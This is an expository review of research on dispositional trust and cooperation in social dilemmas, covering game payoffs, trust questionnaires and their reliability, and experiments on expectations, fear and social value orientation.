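# Dispositional trust and cooperation in social dilemmas: evidence from social psychology and neuroscience

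## Social dilemmas and what it means to be a trusting person

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, yet everyone does better if everyone cooperates. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) gives overfishing as an example. Any one crew earns more by landing a bigger catch, but if every crew does so, the fish stock collapses. Deciding whether to vote or to donate to a donor-funded radio station poses the same kind of dilemma. Psychologists and economists study these conflicts with small games played for real money, and they find that people behave very differently even when their payoffs are identical. One possible explanation is dispositional trust, a person's stable, general expectation that other people, including strangers, are trustworthy.

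The differences persist when experimenters remove the practical reasons for generosity. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, put British adults and Austrian students into anonymous groups of four for a single decision. Each participant chose how much of a sum of money to pay into a pot that benefited all four equally. Nobody could build a reputation or take revenge, and a participant who wanted only money would have paid in nothing. Participants paid in 40 to 50% of their money on average, with wide variation between individuals. In a similar game with groups of three in Chile, *An experimental look at trust, bargaining, and public goods in fishing communities* found that 41% of participants gave their whole endowment and about 4% gave nothing.

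In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Thirteen would contribute nothing, whatever the others gave, and four would match the average exactly. Another 18 would give more as the average rose, though usually by less than the full increase.

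A personality trait could explain these differences only if they persist, and they seem to. In the experiment described in *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, the same people made decisions in ten different situations and behaved fairly consistently across them. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found that cooperative behaviour was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. So people probably do differ in some lasting way, but that difference may not be trust, since a person might also cooperate reliably out of kindness or a sense of duty.

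### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, illustrate the payoffs with amounts from $1 to $4:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get $3, partner gets $3 | You get $1, partner gets $4 |
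| **You defect** | You get $4, partner gets $1 | You get $2, partner gets $2 |

The four payoffs are known as the temptation ($4 for defecting against a cooperator), the reward ($3 for mutual cooperation), the punishment ($2 for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff ($1 for cooperating with a defector). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, add the usual second condition that twice the reward must exceed the temptation plus the sucker's payoff. Here $6 exceeds $5, so two cooperators together earn more than any other pair.

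If a player's partner cooperates, defecting pays $4 and cooperating pays $3. If the partner defects, defecting pays $2 and cooperating pays $1. Defecting earns a dollar more either way, so it is the dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about their own money. Yet two players who both reason this way get $2 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

The payoffs in that table give a player two reasons to defect. One is greed for the extra dollar from exploiting a cooperator, and the other is fear of losing a dollar by cooperating when the partner defects. Trust can reduce the fear but not the greed, since a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting. For trust to produce cooperation here, the player must also want something besides the largest possible payoff.

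Gächter and colleagues note that many people cooperate even in carefully controlled, anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas. This does not make them irrational, since the dollar amounts are only the material payoffs and may leave out other things the players value.

### The public goods game

A public goods game extends the conflict to a group. In the version that Fischbacher and colleagues used, each of four players holds 20 tokens, keeps some and pays the rest into a common pot. Each player then earns:

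payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × group total

The group total is the sum of all four contributions, including the player's own. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group as a whole gets 1.6 tokens back for each token that it puts in. The contributor personally gets back only 0.4, and so loses 0.6 by contributing. Some extreme cases show what follows:

| What the group does | Payoff to a contributor of 20 | Payoff to a contributor of 0 | Group's total earnings |
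|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute everything, one nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes everything, three nothing | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

A lone free rider keeps their own 20 tokens and gets 24 from the pot of 60, for a total of 44. A lone contributor gets 8, which is 0.4 times their own 20. Moving from full contribution to none gains a player 12 tokens whatever the others do. The player gets 44 instead of 32 if the others contribute everything, and 20 instead of 8 if they contribute nothing. Expectations about the others therefore don't affect which choice earns the most. If expectations change what people do, it must be for some reason other than the wish to earn more in this one game.

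Struwe and colleagues doubled the return on each token put into the pot, from 0.4 to 0.8, while keeping the endowment unchanged. Average contributions changed by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. By contrast, Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The literature on trust draws on both games, which model the same kind of conflict, but a finding from one does not necessarily apply to the other.

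### Four things that go by the name of trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least four different things, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

Dispositional trust, which some researchers call general trust or propensity to trust, is a person's tendency to trust people in general. People bring this trait to every new encounter, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Thöni, Tyran and Wengström (2010), in *Microfoundations of Social Capital*, describe the related idea of "thin" trust, which is trust towards a generalised, unknown other. One-off anonymous games are well suited to studying this kind of trust because the players have no other information to go on.

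A state expectation is what a person expects these particular partners to do in this particular game. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs, trust, and risk in contributions to a public good*, measured it directly by asking each player to guess the average contribution of the other three group members. Players earned 9 points for an exact guess, 6 for missing by one token and 3 for missing by two. The average guess was 7.32 tokens out of 20, slightly above the average contribution of 6.83.

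A person's dispositional trust can differ from their state expectation. Someone who thinks well of people in general may expect no cooperation from a partner who has just defected three times in a row, and a deeply suspicious person may confidently expect cooperation from a group of old friends. Balliet and Van Lange note that studies of social dilemmas have used both as measures of trust, so interpreting a link between "trust" and cooperation requires knowing which one the researchers measured.

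The trust game, introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995), measures a behaviour, sending money. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The sender decides how much to pass on, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender passes on all $10, the receiver holds $40 and could return $20, leaving both players with $20, or return nothing, leaving the sender with nothing. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing.

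Real players did otherwise. According to EconPort's online handbook entry *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 senders passed something on, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers who got more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than the sender had sent. On average, senders ended up about 50 cents worse off.

That small loss is a reason to doubt that sending measures trust alone. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that later studies have repeatedly found the same loss, so people who saw sending purely as an investment would be making bad investments again and again. Some senders may simply want the other player to have more money. Thöni and colleagues list other influences, including attitudes to risk and a specific dislike of being betrayed. The evidence on risk is mixed, though.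 Kocher and colleagues also had their participants choose between lotteries, and found that caution in those choices did not predict how much a person sent.

The fourth meaning of trust is confidence in a particular person or authority. People trust a sister, a doctor or the tax office for reasons specific to each, such as a shared history or a record of competence. Thöni and colleagues use the term "thick" trust for trust that grows out of repeated dealings within a social network. A person can have plenty of it and still be wary of strangers. Balliet and Van Lange mention a related idea, assurance, which is the expectation that others will cooperate because it serves their own interests. If a court will fine anyone who cheats, for example, people can expect honest dealing without thinking well of anyone.

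These distinctions affect the interpretation of even simple findings. In the experiment by Struwe and colleagues, participants who afterwards named mistrust as a motive had contributed about 15 percentage points less of their endowment than those who did not. This difference is weak evidence for the importance of dispositional trust, because participants were explaining a decision they had just made about three specific (if anonymous) people. Their answers may reflect a state expectation, or even an excuse, rather than how they regard people in general.

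### Caring about others and trusting them

Trust concerns what a person expects from others. Social value orientation concerns what a person wants for them: it is how much weight someone gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. As an invented illustration, suppose that you must choose how to divide money between yourself and a stranger whom you will never meet, and that you have two options:

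- $8 for you and $8 for the stranger
- $10 for you and $4 for the stranger

The stranger has no move to make, so trust plays no part. Someone who chooses $8 each over $10 for themselves and $4 for the stranger gives up $2 so that the stranger can have $4 more. People who tend to choose this way are called prosocials, because their orientation favours joint or equal outcomes. Those who tend to take the $10 are called proselfs and favour their own outcomes. Van Lange and colleagues describe models that break a person's orientation down into separate weights on their own outcome, the other person's outcome and equality between the two.

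The weights help explain how trust could matter in a game where defection always earns more. A player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma might dislike inequality and mentally subtract 50 cents for every dollar of difference between the two payoffs. For this player, mutual cooperation is still worth $3 and mutual defection is still worth $2. Exploiting a cooperator is worth only $2.50, because the $3 gap subtracts $1.50, and being exploited is worth minus 50 cents.

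Defection no longer dominates, because this player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Their choice now depends on what they expect the partner to do. With these numbers, they should cooperate only if they think the chance of the partner cooperating is above five in six. In Van Lange and colleagues' terms, the player has transformed the given payoffs into effective ones. The result has the structure of an "assurance dilemma", or trust dilemma, in which both players do best when both cooperate.

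A pure proself who trusts the partner still has no reason to cooperate, and expects to collect $4 instead of $2 by defecting. Researchers who relate trust to cooperation therefore have to check whether their trusting participants were also their prosocial ones, because the players' values could otherwise explain some or all of the link.

### The claim under examination

*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) reports an economics experiment in which members of four-person groups decided one after another whether to contribute. The paper sorts players into behavioural types, such as free riders and conditional cooperators (people who contribute more when others do), and suggests dispositional trust as one possible explanation for the differences in behaviour that these types do not account for.

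This suggestion and its background contain four claims: that trusting people cooperate more, that they see others as treating them more fairly, that brain imaging shows dispositional trust playing a role in decisions to cooperate, and that the trait may explain differences that remain after researchers sort people into types.

These statements come from research traditions whose methods and questions often differ. The link with cooperation comes mainly from social psychologists running social dilemma games. The fairness evidence comes largely from organisational behaviour, the study of how people act at work, and the imaging evidence from neuroscience. Behavioural types are a tool of experimental economics. The paper's citations sometimes mix these fields. For the statement about fairness, it cites Bianchi and Brockner (2012), who did study perceptions of fairness, alongside a 1980 review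 of social dilemmas by Dawes and a 1986 experiment by Yamagishi on paying for a system of sanctions.

Each statement needs its own evidence. An employee may judge a manager's decision perfectly fair and still keep every token in a public goods game. Trusting and distrustful people may show different brain activity and still make the same choice. The statement about remaining heterogeneity is the hardest to test, because this requires measuring trust and identifying types in the same people, then checking whether trust improves predictions once the types are known. The experiment in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* could not provide this test because, to keep the design simple, it included no measure of trust.

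## How dispositional trust is measured

Researchers adding a measure of trust to a public goods game would probably use a questionnaire, since a few questions take only a minute or two to answer. Trust questionnaires do not all measure the same thing. Some mix trust in strangers with trust in teachers or the courts, and one popular index includes a question about fairness. Any correlation between "trust" and something else therefore depends partly on which questionnaire the researchers chose.

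### Scales from psychology

The psychologist Julian Rotter published the Interpersonal Trust Scale in 1967. He defined trust as a general expectation that one can rely on what other people say or promise. Respondents rate how far they agree with 25 statements, such as that parents usually keep their promises, and the ratings add up to one score. Some statements concern particular people and institutions, such as friends, teachers and the United Nations, and others concern optimism about society (Evans and Revelle, 2008, *Survey and behavioral measurements of interpersonal trust*). So a respondent who trusts teachers but not strangers can get the same score as someone with the opposite views. This may be one reason Rotter found no correlation between these scores and behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma.

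Lawrence Wrightsman's Philosophies of Human Nature scale, from 1964, is even broader. Its 84 statements measure six beliefs about what people are like, including how trustworthy, altruistic and strong-willed they are. Researchers interested in trust have to score the trustworthiness statements separately, because a total would also include the other beliefs.

Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, wanted to compare cooperation across cultures and focused on beliefs about people in general. The resulting General Trust Scale has six items, such as the statement that most people are basically honest. The sociologist Karl Schuessler published another set of items in 1982. Bianchi and Brockner, in *In the Eyes of the Beholder*, gave five of them to 220 working Americans, who rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "Most people can be trusted". Another was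 that it is hard to work out whom to trust these days, and the researchers reversed its ratings so that a high number always meant more trust. Each person's score was their average rating.

Psychologists usually describe the reliability of such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the items correlate more strongly with each other and when there are more of them. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, the standardised version is:

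alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Evans and Revelle built a seven-item trust scale with an average inter-item correlation of .28, which implies a standardized alpha of .73. The five Schuessler items had an alpha of .82.

A good alpha shows that a scale's items correlate with one another, but not that they measure trust. To build their trust scale, Evans and Revelle had more than 8,000 website visitors rate samples from a pool of personality items. The final seven include three reverse-scored items, "Retreat from others", "Feel short-changed in life" and "Find it hard to forgive others", and only two of the seven are about other people's honesty. Scores correlated at −.57 with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, so a low score could come from an anxious or withdrawn person who does not distrust strangers. The scale did predict how much students invested in a trust game in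 a second study with 90 participants.

### Who are "most people"?

Large surveys rarely have room for 25 statements. The US General Social Survey, which began in 1972, asks one question, whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The World Values Survey uses almost the same wording. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) report in *Measuring Trust* that 39.9% of Americans chose the trusting answer between 1972 and 1996.

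One problem with the standard question is that its two answers are not opposites, since someone can think most people are honest and still lock the car. *Measuring Trust* (Naef and Schupp, 2009) describes a comparison by Miller and Mitamura in which Japanese students seemed more trusting than American students on this question. When Miller and Mitamura measured trust and caution separately, the Americans were both more trusting and more cautious.

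Another problem is that respondents have to decide for themselves who "most people" are. One may think of neighbours and colleagues, and another of strangers on a train. In Naef and Schupp's student survey, answers to the standard question correlated at .53 with trust in strangers, but also at .34 with trust in people the respondent knew and .29 with trust in institutions. Only trust in strangers is directly relevant to predicting behaviour towards an anonymous partner in an experiment.

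Naef and Schupp tried to fix both problems with four separate items for the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. Respondents rated their agreement with these three statements:

- In general, you can trust people.
- Nowadays, you can't rely on anybody.
- When dealing with strangers, it's better to be cautious before trusting them.

Respondents also rated how much they trusted strangers on first meeting. Among 3,180 respondents, answers to these items clustered together, separately from answers about friends and family and answers about institutions such as parliament or the police. So the scale seems to isolate trust in strangers, although its alpha is only .66.

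### The fairness question inside the trust index

Besides the trust question, the General Social Survey has respondents say whether most people would take advantage of them given the chance or would "try to be fair", and whether people mostly "try to be helpful" or look out for themselves. Researchers often combine all three answers into a trust index, because three questions are more reliable than one. Bianchi and Brockner averaged the three for 1,115 American employees, with an alpha of .65, and found that people with higher scores saw their workplaces as fairer.

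Part of that link may come from the index itself, which already contains a belief about fairness. As an invented example, suppose that answers to the fairness question correlate at .30 with how fairly people think their employer treats them, while answers to the other two questions have no correlation with it at all. An alpha of .65 implies that the three answers correlate with each other at about .38. The correlation between the index and perceived fairness at work is then:

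.30 / √(3 + 6 × .38) = .13

With a large enough sample, a researcher would find that "trusting" people see their employers as fairer, even though the trust question contributed nothing.

The fairness question arguably belongs in the index, since expecting fair treatment is part of trusting people, but including it means that the correlation partly links one belief about fairness with another. The two beliefs still differ, because a person can think that strangers would try to be fair without thinking that their employer handles promotions fairly. Bianchi and Brockner also found the link using the Schuessler items, so the survey's fairness question cannot be the whole explanation. The simplest check would be to rerun the analysis with the trust question alone.

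Another reason to keep the trust and fairness questions separate comes from a Danish experiment by Thöni and colleagues, in which 1,488 people answered both questions and played two versions of a public goods game. People who gave the trusting answer tended to contribute more for any given expectation about the others, but they were no more optimistic about what the others would do. People who thought others were fair expected higher contributions, but did not contribute more once the researchers accounted for that expectation.

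Thöni and colleagues suggest that the phrase "you can't be too careful" in the trust question makes respondents think about their own conduct, although researchers usually treat the question as a measure of expectations. An index that adds the answers together would hide differences in what the questions measure. The result may not hold everywhere, since they note that Sapienza, Toldra and Zingales found nearly the opposite for the trust question among MBA students playing a trust game.

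### Stability and heritability

A disposition should last, so people's answers should not change much from one month to the next. Naef and Schupp asked 193 people their questions twice, six weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at .48. About a third of the respondents had the same score both times, 37% had become more trusting and 30% less trusting. Naef and Schupp call this "high" in their abstract and "only moderately stable" in the text, and the second description fits better.

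Some of the movement is probably measurement error. If nobody's trust had changed, the correlation between the two occasions would equal the reliability of the scale. With a reliability of .66, a correlation of .48 implies that people's underlying trust correlated at about .73 (.48 / .66). Naef and Schupp prefer a reliability estimate of .81, which gives .59 and implies more real change. In either case, a single questionnaire measures partly a lasting trait and partly how the person felt that day.

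The answers also depend a little on the circumstances of the survey. In an experiment that varied question order, respondents who saw the trust items late in a long questionnaire gave slightly more trusting answers than those who saw them early. People who try to make a good impression also scored higher, though the correlation was only .11.

Rotter thought that people form their general view of others from early experiences of trust. Glaeser and colleagues looked for such effects in a trust game, but neither parental divorce nor childhood violence predicted how much money a student sent. Twin studies can test whether genes play a part. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in trust than fraternal twins, genes probably account for some of the variation.

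Martin Reimann, Oliver Schilke and Karen Cook used this method with female twins in *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* (2017). They found a genetic contribution to how much money the women sent to a partner, but none to how much they took from one. These findings about behaviour in a game may not apply to questionnaire scores, because the two are only loosely related.

### Do trusting answers predict trusting behaviour?

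Glaeser and colleagues had Harvard students fill in a long survey and, three to four weeks later, play a trust game. Each sender had $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed on. Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of twelve attitude measures in the survey, including Rotter's scale, ten did not predict how much people sent.

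The two questions that predicted sending were both about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more on average. With twelve measures, one or two could be significant by chance, as Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge. But these questions predicted sending between strangers and not between friends, as they should if they measure trust in strangers. They also predicted behaviour in another task, in which students put a price on having an experimenter drop an envelope in a public place. The envelope contained $10 and was addressed to the student, so its value depended on whether a passer-by would send it on. Students who trusted strangers valued it at 68 cents more.

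The experiment was not a very sensitive test of the standard question. The margin of error around the 22 cents runs from about $1.80 less to $2.20 more, so the true effect could be sizeable. Also, 71% of senders passed on the full $15, which left little variation to explain. The students met their partners before playing, and some pairs were already friends, so their decisions may have depended more on what they thought of their partner than on their view of people in general.

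Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2002), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, ran a similar game with a representative sample of 429 German adults and did find a small link. Each player had €10, and the experimenters doubled money sent in either direction. Partners never met, and players sealed their decisions in envelopes so that the interviewer could not see them. Naef and Schupp later combined these data with further rounds of the same game, so their results do not independently confirm the link. The table below shows how strongly different kinds of question correlated with the amount sent.

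| Questions | Harvard students | Germans, 2002 | Germans, 2002–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of senders | 96 | about 210 | about 1,660 |
| Trust in people, including strangers | Only the two items on strangers significant | .14 | .12 |
| Fairness and helpfulness | Not significant | .11, not significant | .07 for fairness, 0 for helpfulness |
| Past trusting behaviour | .22 | .29 | .16 |

The questions in the last row ask how often respondents lend money to friends, lend them possessions or leave their door unlocked. In all three samples, these questions about behaviour did at least as well as questions about attitudes, even though they mostly concern friends and not strangers. This may be because they pick up generosity as well as trust. Fehr and colleagues raise this possibility because past behaviour predicted sending even among people who expected the same return.

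At Harvard, the three-question trust index correlated at .34 with the share of the money that recipients gave back, so it predicted who was trustworthy better than it predicted who would trust others. In Germany, however, Fehr and colleagues found that none of the trust questions came close to predicting how much people returned.

Bellemare and Kröger (2005), in *On Representative Social Capital*, ran a trust game with a representative Dutch panel, whose members played at home on a computer or television. They found that the World Values Survey question and the game lead to significantly different conclusions about which groups are more trusting. Kocher and colleagues and Naef and Schupp cite the 2007 version of this work as showing a positive link between survey answers and sending, but Thöni and colleagues say it found no significant link, so it is weak support for either side. Naef and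 Schupp also list six studies besides Glaeser and colleagues' that found no correlation for the standard question, so the German results do not settle whether the question predicts sending.

Answers to questions about strangers weakly predict sending, and answers to the standard question do so less reliably. Even in the largest sample the correlation was .12, so answers and behaviour shared 1 to 2% of their variation.

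### Why the trust game is an imperfect yardstick

A questionnaire and a trust game could correlate weakly because the game measures more than trust. People also send money because they are generous or like taking risks. Someone who sends $5 as a gift, expecting nothing back, gets the same trust score as someone who sends $5 and expects $8 back.

Conversely, a person with a high opinion of strangers may keep all the money because they dislike any chance of a loss. Senders at Harvard passed on $12.41 on average and got back $12.30, so they made no profit, as in the original trust game.

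The evidence on how much these other motives matter is mixed. Naef and Schupp found that Germans who described themselves as willing to take risks sent somewhat more (a correlation of .13). Kocher and colleagues cite a study by Schechter in rural Paraguay, where behavior in a risk experiment correlated with the amount sent, and two other studies that found no correlation. Naef and Schupp also found that people who volunteered more often sent slightly more (.06), but Glaeser and colleagues found no link with volunteering or giving to the poor. Expectations seem to matter more. In Naef and Schupp's data, one measure of what senders expected from their partner had a correlation of .31 with the amount sent.

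If questionnaires mainly measure expectations, they should predict what a sender expects better than what the sender does. Naef and Schupp found that scores on their trust scale correlated at .23 with the average return senders expected, compared with .12 for the amount sent. Fehr and colleagues found that their trust items no longer significantly predicted sending once they controlled for the expected return, which they took as a sign that trust works through expectations. However, the estimated effect fell only from 0.33 to 0.26, and the sample was slightly smaller, so the loss of significance is weak evidence on its own.

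Trust games can correlate weakly with other behavioural measures as well as with questionnaires. In the Harvard experiment, the amount a student sent correlated at only .16 with the value the student put on the dropped envelope, although both tasks were supposed to measure trusting behaviour. Because the two behaviours were so weakly related, no questionnaire could closely match both.

### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

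Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, an effect called attenuation. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that dispositional trust and cooperativeness really correlate at .30. A researcher measures trust with the three-question survey index, which has a reliability of .65, and cooperativeness with a single decision in a public goods game. People's decisions vary from one game to the next, so suppose that the reliability of one decision is .50. The researcher should expect to observe:

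.30 × √(.65 × .50) = .17

At the true correlation, the two traits share 9% of their variation, but their measured scores would share about 3%. If the three questions are equally good, the trust question alone has a reliability of about .38, and using only that question lowers the expected correlation to .13.

The same formula can also be used to correct an observed correlation for measurement error. With a reliability of .66 for Naef and Schupp's scale and the same assumed .50 for a single decision, their correlation of .12 between trust and sending becomes .12 / .57, or .21. Measurement error may therefore hide a good part of the relationship, but the corrected correlation is still weak.

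The correction also fails when two measures share content or errors, which can make the observed correlation too high. For example, a trust index that includes a question about fairness can correlate too strongly with perceived fairness. Measurement error, meanwhile, tends to make the link between trust and cooperation look weaker than it is. A larger correlation with fairness than with cooperation is therefore not enough to show that trust matters more for how people judge others than for how they act.

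## How trust can lead to cooperation: expectations and the fear of being exploited

Trust alone gives people no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The best-known account of what else is needed is goal/expectation theory, which the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed in 1977 after reviewing 20 years of research on experimental games. As Van Lange and colleagues summarise it, people cooperate only if they have the goal of cooperating and expect others to cooperate too. Someone who wants mutual cooperation but expects the partner to defect will defect in self-defence, while someone who expects cooperation but wants only money will defect to take advantage of it.

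Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe the goal as a desire to maximise joint outcomes, which is close to a prosocial value orientation. The expectation is a state, which dispositional trust can shape. A player who knows nothing about an anonymous partner has to rely on a general view of people, so a trusting player should expect more cooperation than a suspicious one.

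### Greed, fear and the point at which a player cooperates

Greed and fear, the two temptations to defect, are differences between payoffs. Greed is the temptation payoff minus the reward, and fear is the punishment minus the sucker's payoff. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words only for these differences, not for feelings, so fear is the same for a calm player and an anxious one in the same game. With payoffs of $4, $3, $2 and $1, greed and fear are both $1.

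A small model makes the theory easier to test. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out a good deal. Call the four payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff). A player thinks that the partner will cooperate with probability p, and values mutual cooperation by an extra amount g on top of the money. The two choices are then worth:

- cooperating: p(R + g) + (1 − p)S
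- defecting: pT + (1 − p)P

The player cooperates if the first is larger, which simplifies to:

p(R + g − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what the player gains by cooperating with a cooperator, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is the fear, weighted by the chance of meeting a defector. If g is larger than the greed, the condition becomes:

p > fear / (fear + g − greed)

Here g is the goal and p is the expectation. The table shows how high p must be in the game with payoffs of $4, $3, $2 and $1, and in a version that raises the sucker's payoff to $2 so that a cooperator loses nothing to a defector.

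| Extra value of mutual cooperation (g) | Fear of $1 | No fear |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Never cooperates | Never cooperates |
| $1.50 | Cooperates if p > 2/3 | Cooperates at any p above 0 |
| $2 | Cooperates if p > 1/2 | Cooperates at any p above 0 |
| $3 | Cooperates if p > 1/3 | Cooperates at any p above 0 |

Suppose a trusting player puts the chance of cooperation at 70% and a distrustful one puts it at 40%. If both have a g of $2, the trusting player cooperates and the distrustful one defects, but both cooperate if the experimenter removes the fear. If both have a g of zero, both defect despite their difference in trust.

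Trust should matter mainly among people who want mutual cooperation. It should also stop mattering when there is no fear of being exploited, because distrustful players should then start cooperating, as trusting players already do.

### Removing the fear

Parks and Hulbert (1995), in *High And Low Trusters' Responses To Fear in a Payoff Matrix*, tested the claim about fear directly. They compared people with high and low trust in others in a public goods game and a resource dilemma, in which players take from a shared pool and cooperate by taking little. In some versions, a cooperator could end up with no payoff for cooperating, and in others they removed that risk. In both games, high trusters cooperated more often than low trusters when the risk was present, but the two groups cooperated at the same rate when it was absent.

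The details fit the model less well. In the resource dilemma, removing fear made low trusters cooperate more, as the model predicts. In the public goods game, the gap between high and low trusters closed because high trusters cooperated less. The model doesn't explain this, since a player who was willing to cooperate at a risk should be at least as willing without one. Perhaps some high trusters contribute partly to show good faith, which a contribution without risk does less well. This is a guess, and it would mean that trust does something besides raising expectations.

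A broader problem is that fear may have little effect on cooperation overall. Gächter and colleagues varied greed, fear and the gain from mutual cooperation separately across eight prisoner's dilemmas, measuring each as a proportion of the payoffs. Students and online workers played all eight games without learning any results between games. Neither group cooperated more when fear was lower, though both cooperated less when greed was higher. In a further study, each person played only one of the games, and only the gain from mutual cooperation had a significant effect.

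Earlier results had pointed both ways:

- Gächter and colleagues cite a study by Ahn and others that held the reward and punishment payoffs constant. Greed affected cooperation more than fear did.
- They also cite a meta-analysis by Mengel of 73 games in which fear explained cooperation rates best and greed explained nothing further. When they reanalysed its data using only games that met both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, neither had a significant effect.
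- *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?* (2016) reports an experiment that varied the payoff for mutual defection. Fear, greed, efficiency and conditional cooperation all mattered, though some of them only after controlling for the others. But raising the payoff for mutual defection increases the fear and also shrinks the gain from mutual cooperation, so this design cannot cleanly separate the two.

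The results of Gächter and colleagues are also hard for the model to explain because it does not include the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P. It can explain them only if g grows with the gain, so that people care more about cooperating when cooperating achieves more. This seems plausible, but it is an added assumption. The lack of an average effect of fear does not rule out an effect on some people. In Parks and Hulbert's experiment, removing fear raised cooperation in one combination of group and game and lowered it in another, and such effects could cancel out in an average. Under the model, though, we would still expect removing fear to increase cooperation somewhat overall.

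There is better support for a related implication. In the model, the advantage of cooperating over defecting changes with p at a rate of g + fear − greed. Expecting cooperation should therefore do more to encourage cooperation when fear is large relative to greed. Ng, Au and Lai (2024), in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*, give two games that illustrate the contrast:

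| | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Game B | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

A player with a g of 10 cooperates in Game A if p is above 0.8. In Game B, the greed of 20 is larger than the player's g, so the player never cooperates, and expecting cooperation only makes defecting more attractive.

Ng and Au found in 2016 that expectations raise cooperation more in games like A than in games like B. Across three further studies, Ng and colleagues again found that the effect of expectations depended on this feature of the payoffs. They aimed to test this in groups of three to six as well as in pairs, and in one study they manipulated people's expectations instead of just asking about them. All of these studies concern state expectations, so they support the link from expectations to cooperation but don't show how far a trusting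 disposition raises expectations.

### Reactions to a partner's message

A player's disposition might also affect how they interpret new information. In *Trust and Reactions to Messages of Intent in Social Dilemmas*, Parks, Henager and Scamahorn (1996) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent that reciprocated their moves. Partway through, each player received a message that the opponent planned either to cooperate or to compete for the rest of the game.

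Participants responded only to the message that matched their general view of people. Low trusters cooperated less after the competitive message, and high trusters cooperated more after the cooperative one.

If trust only sets the starting value of p, the threshold model implies that low trusters should respond to cooperative messages and high trusters to competitive ones, because those are the messages that could change their decisions. Parks and colleagues found the reverse. As an invented example of the model's prediction, suppose that people cooperate when p is above one half, that a cooperative message is three times as likely to come from a partner who will cooperate as from one who won't, and that a competitive message is three times as likely to come from a partner who will defect. A low truster who starts at p = 0.3 should move to 0.56 after a cooperative message and start cooperating,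 while a high truster who starts at 0.7 should fall to 0.44 after a competitive message and stop.

The simplest explanation is that high and low trusters did not find the messages equally credible. Low trusters may see a promise to cooperate as just what an exploiter would send, while high trusters may take a threat as bluster or a misunderstanding. If so, dispositional trust affects both what people expect and how much evidence it takes to change their expectations.

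A second study supports this interpretation. When the opponent spent a while doing exactly what the message had announced, regardless of the player's moves, low trusters began to respond to the cooperative message and high trusters to the competitive one. This effect depended heavily on the number of these unconditional moves. Low trusters were therefore willing to cooperate once the opponent had acted on the promise, as one would expect if they already wanted mutual cooperation but did not expect the opponent to cooperate.

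The game was repeated, though, which limits the comparison with the model. Even a selfish player can earn more by cooperating for a time with an opponent who reciprocates, so some of the players' reactions may have been strategic.

### People who don't want to cooperate

If cooperation needs a goal as well as an expectation, raising expectations should do little to make proselfs cooperate. *Inducing Cooperative Behavior among Proselfs versus Prosocials* (Boone, Declerck and Kiyonari, 2010) reports three experiments, with 322 people, on what leads each group to cooperate. Participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the incentive to cooperate is weak, and an assurance game, in which it is strong because mutual cooperation pays each player the most. Only some participants received signals that they could trust their partner.

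Prosocials cooperated much more when they had reason to trust, and incentives mattered less to them than to proselfs. The strong incentives of the assurance game made proselfs cooperate much more, but trust did not. Boone and colleagues conclude that cooperation has two different logics, one based on external incentives and the other on trust.

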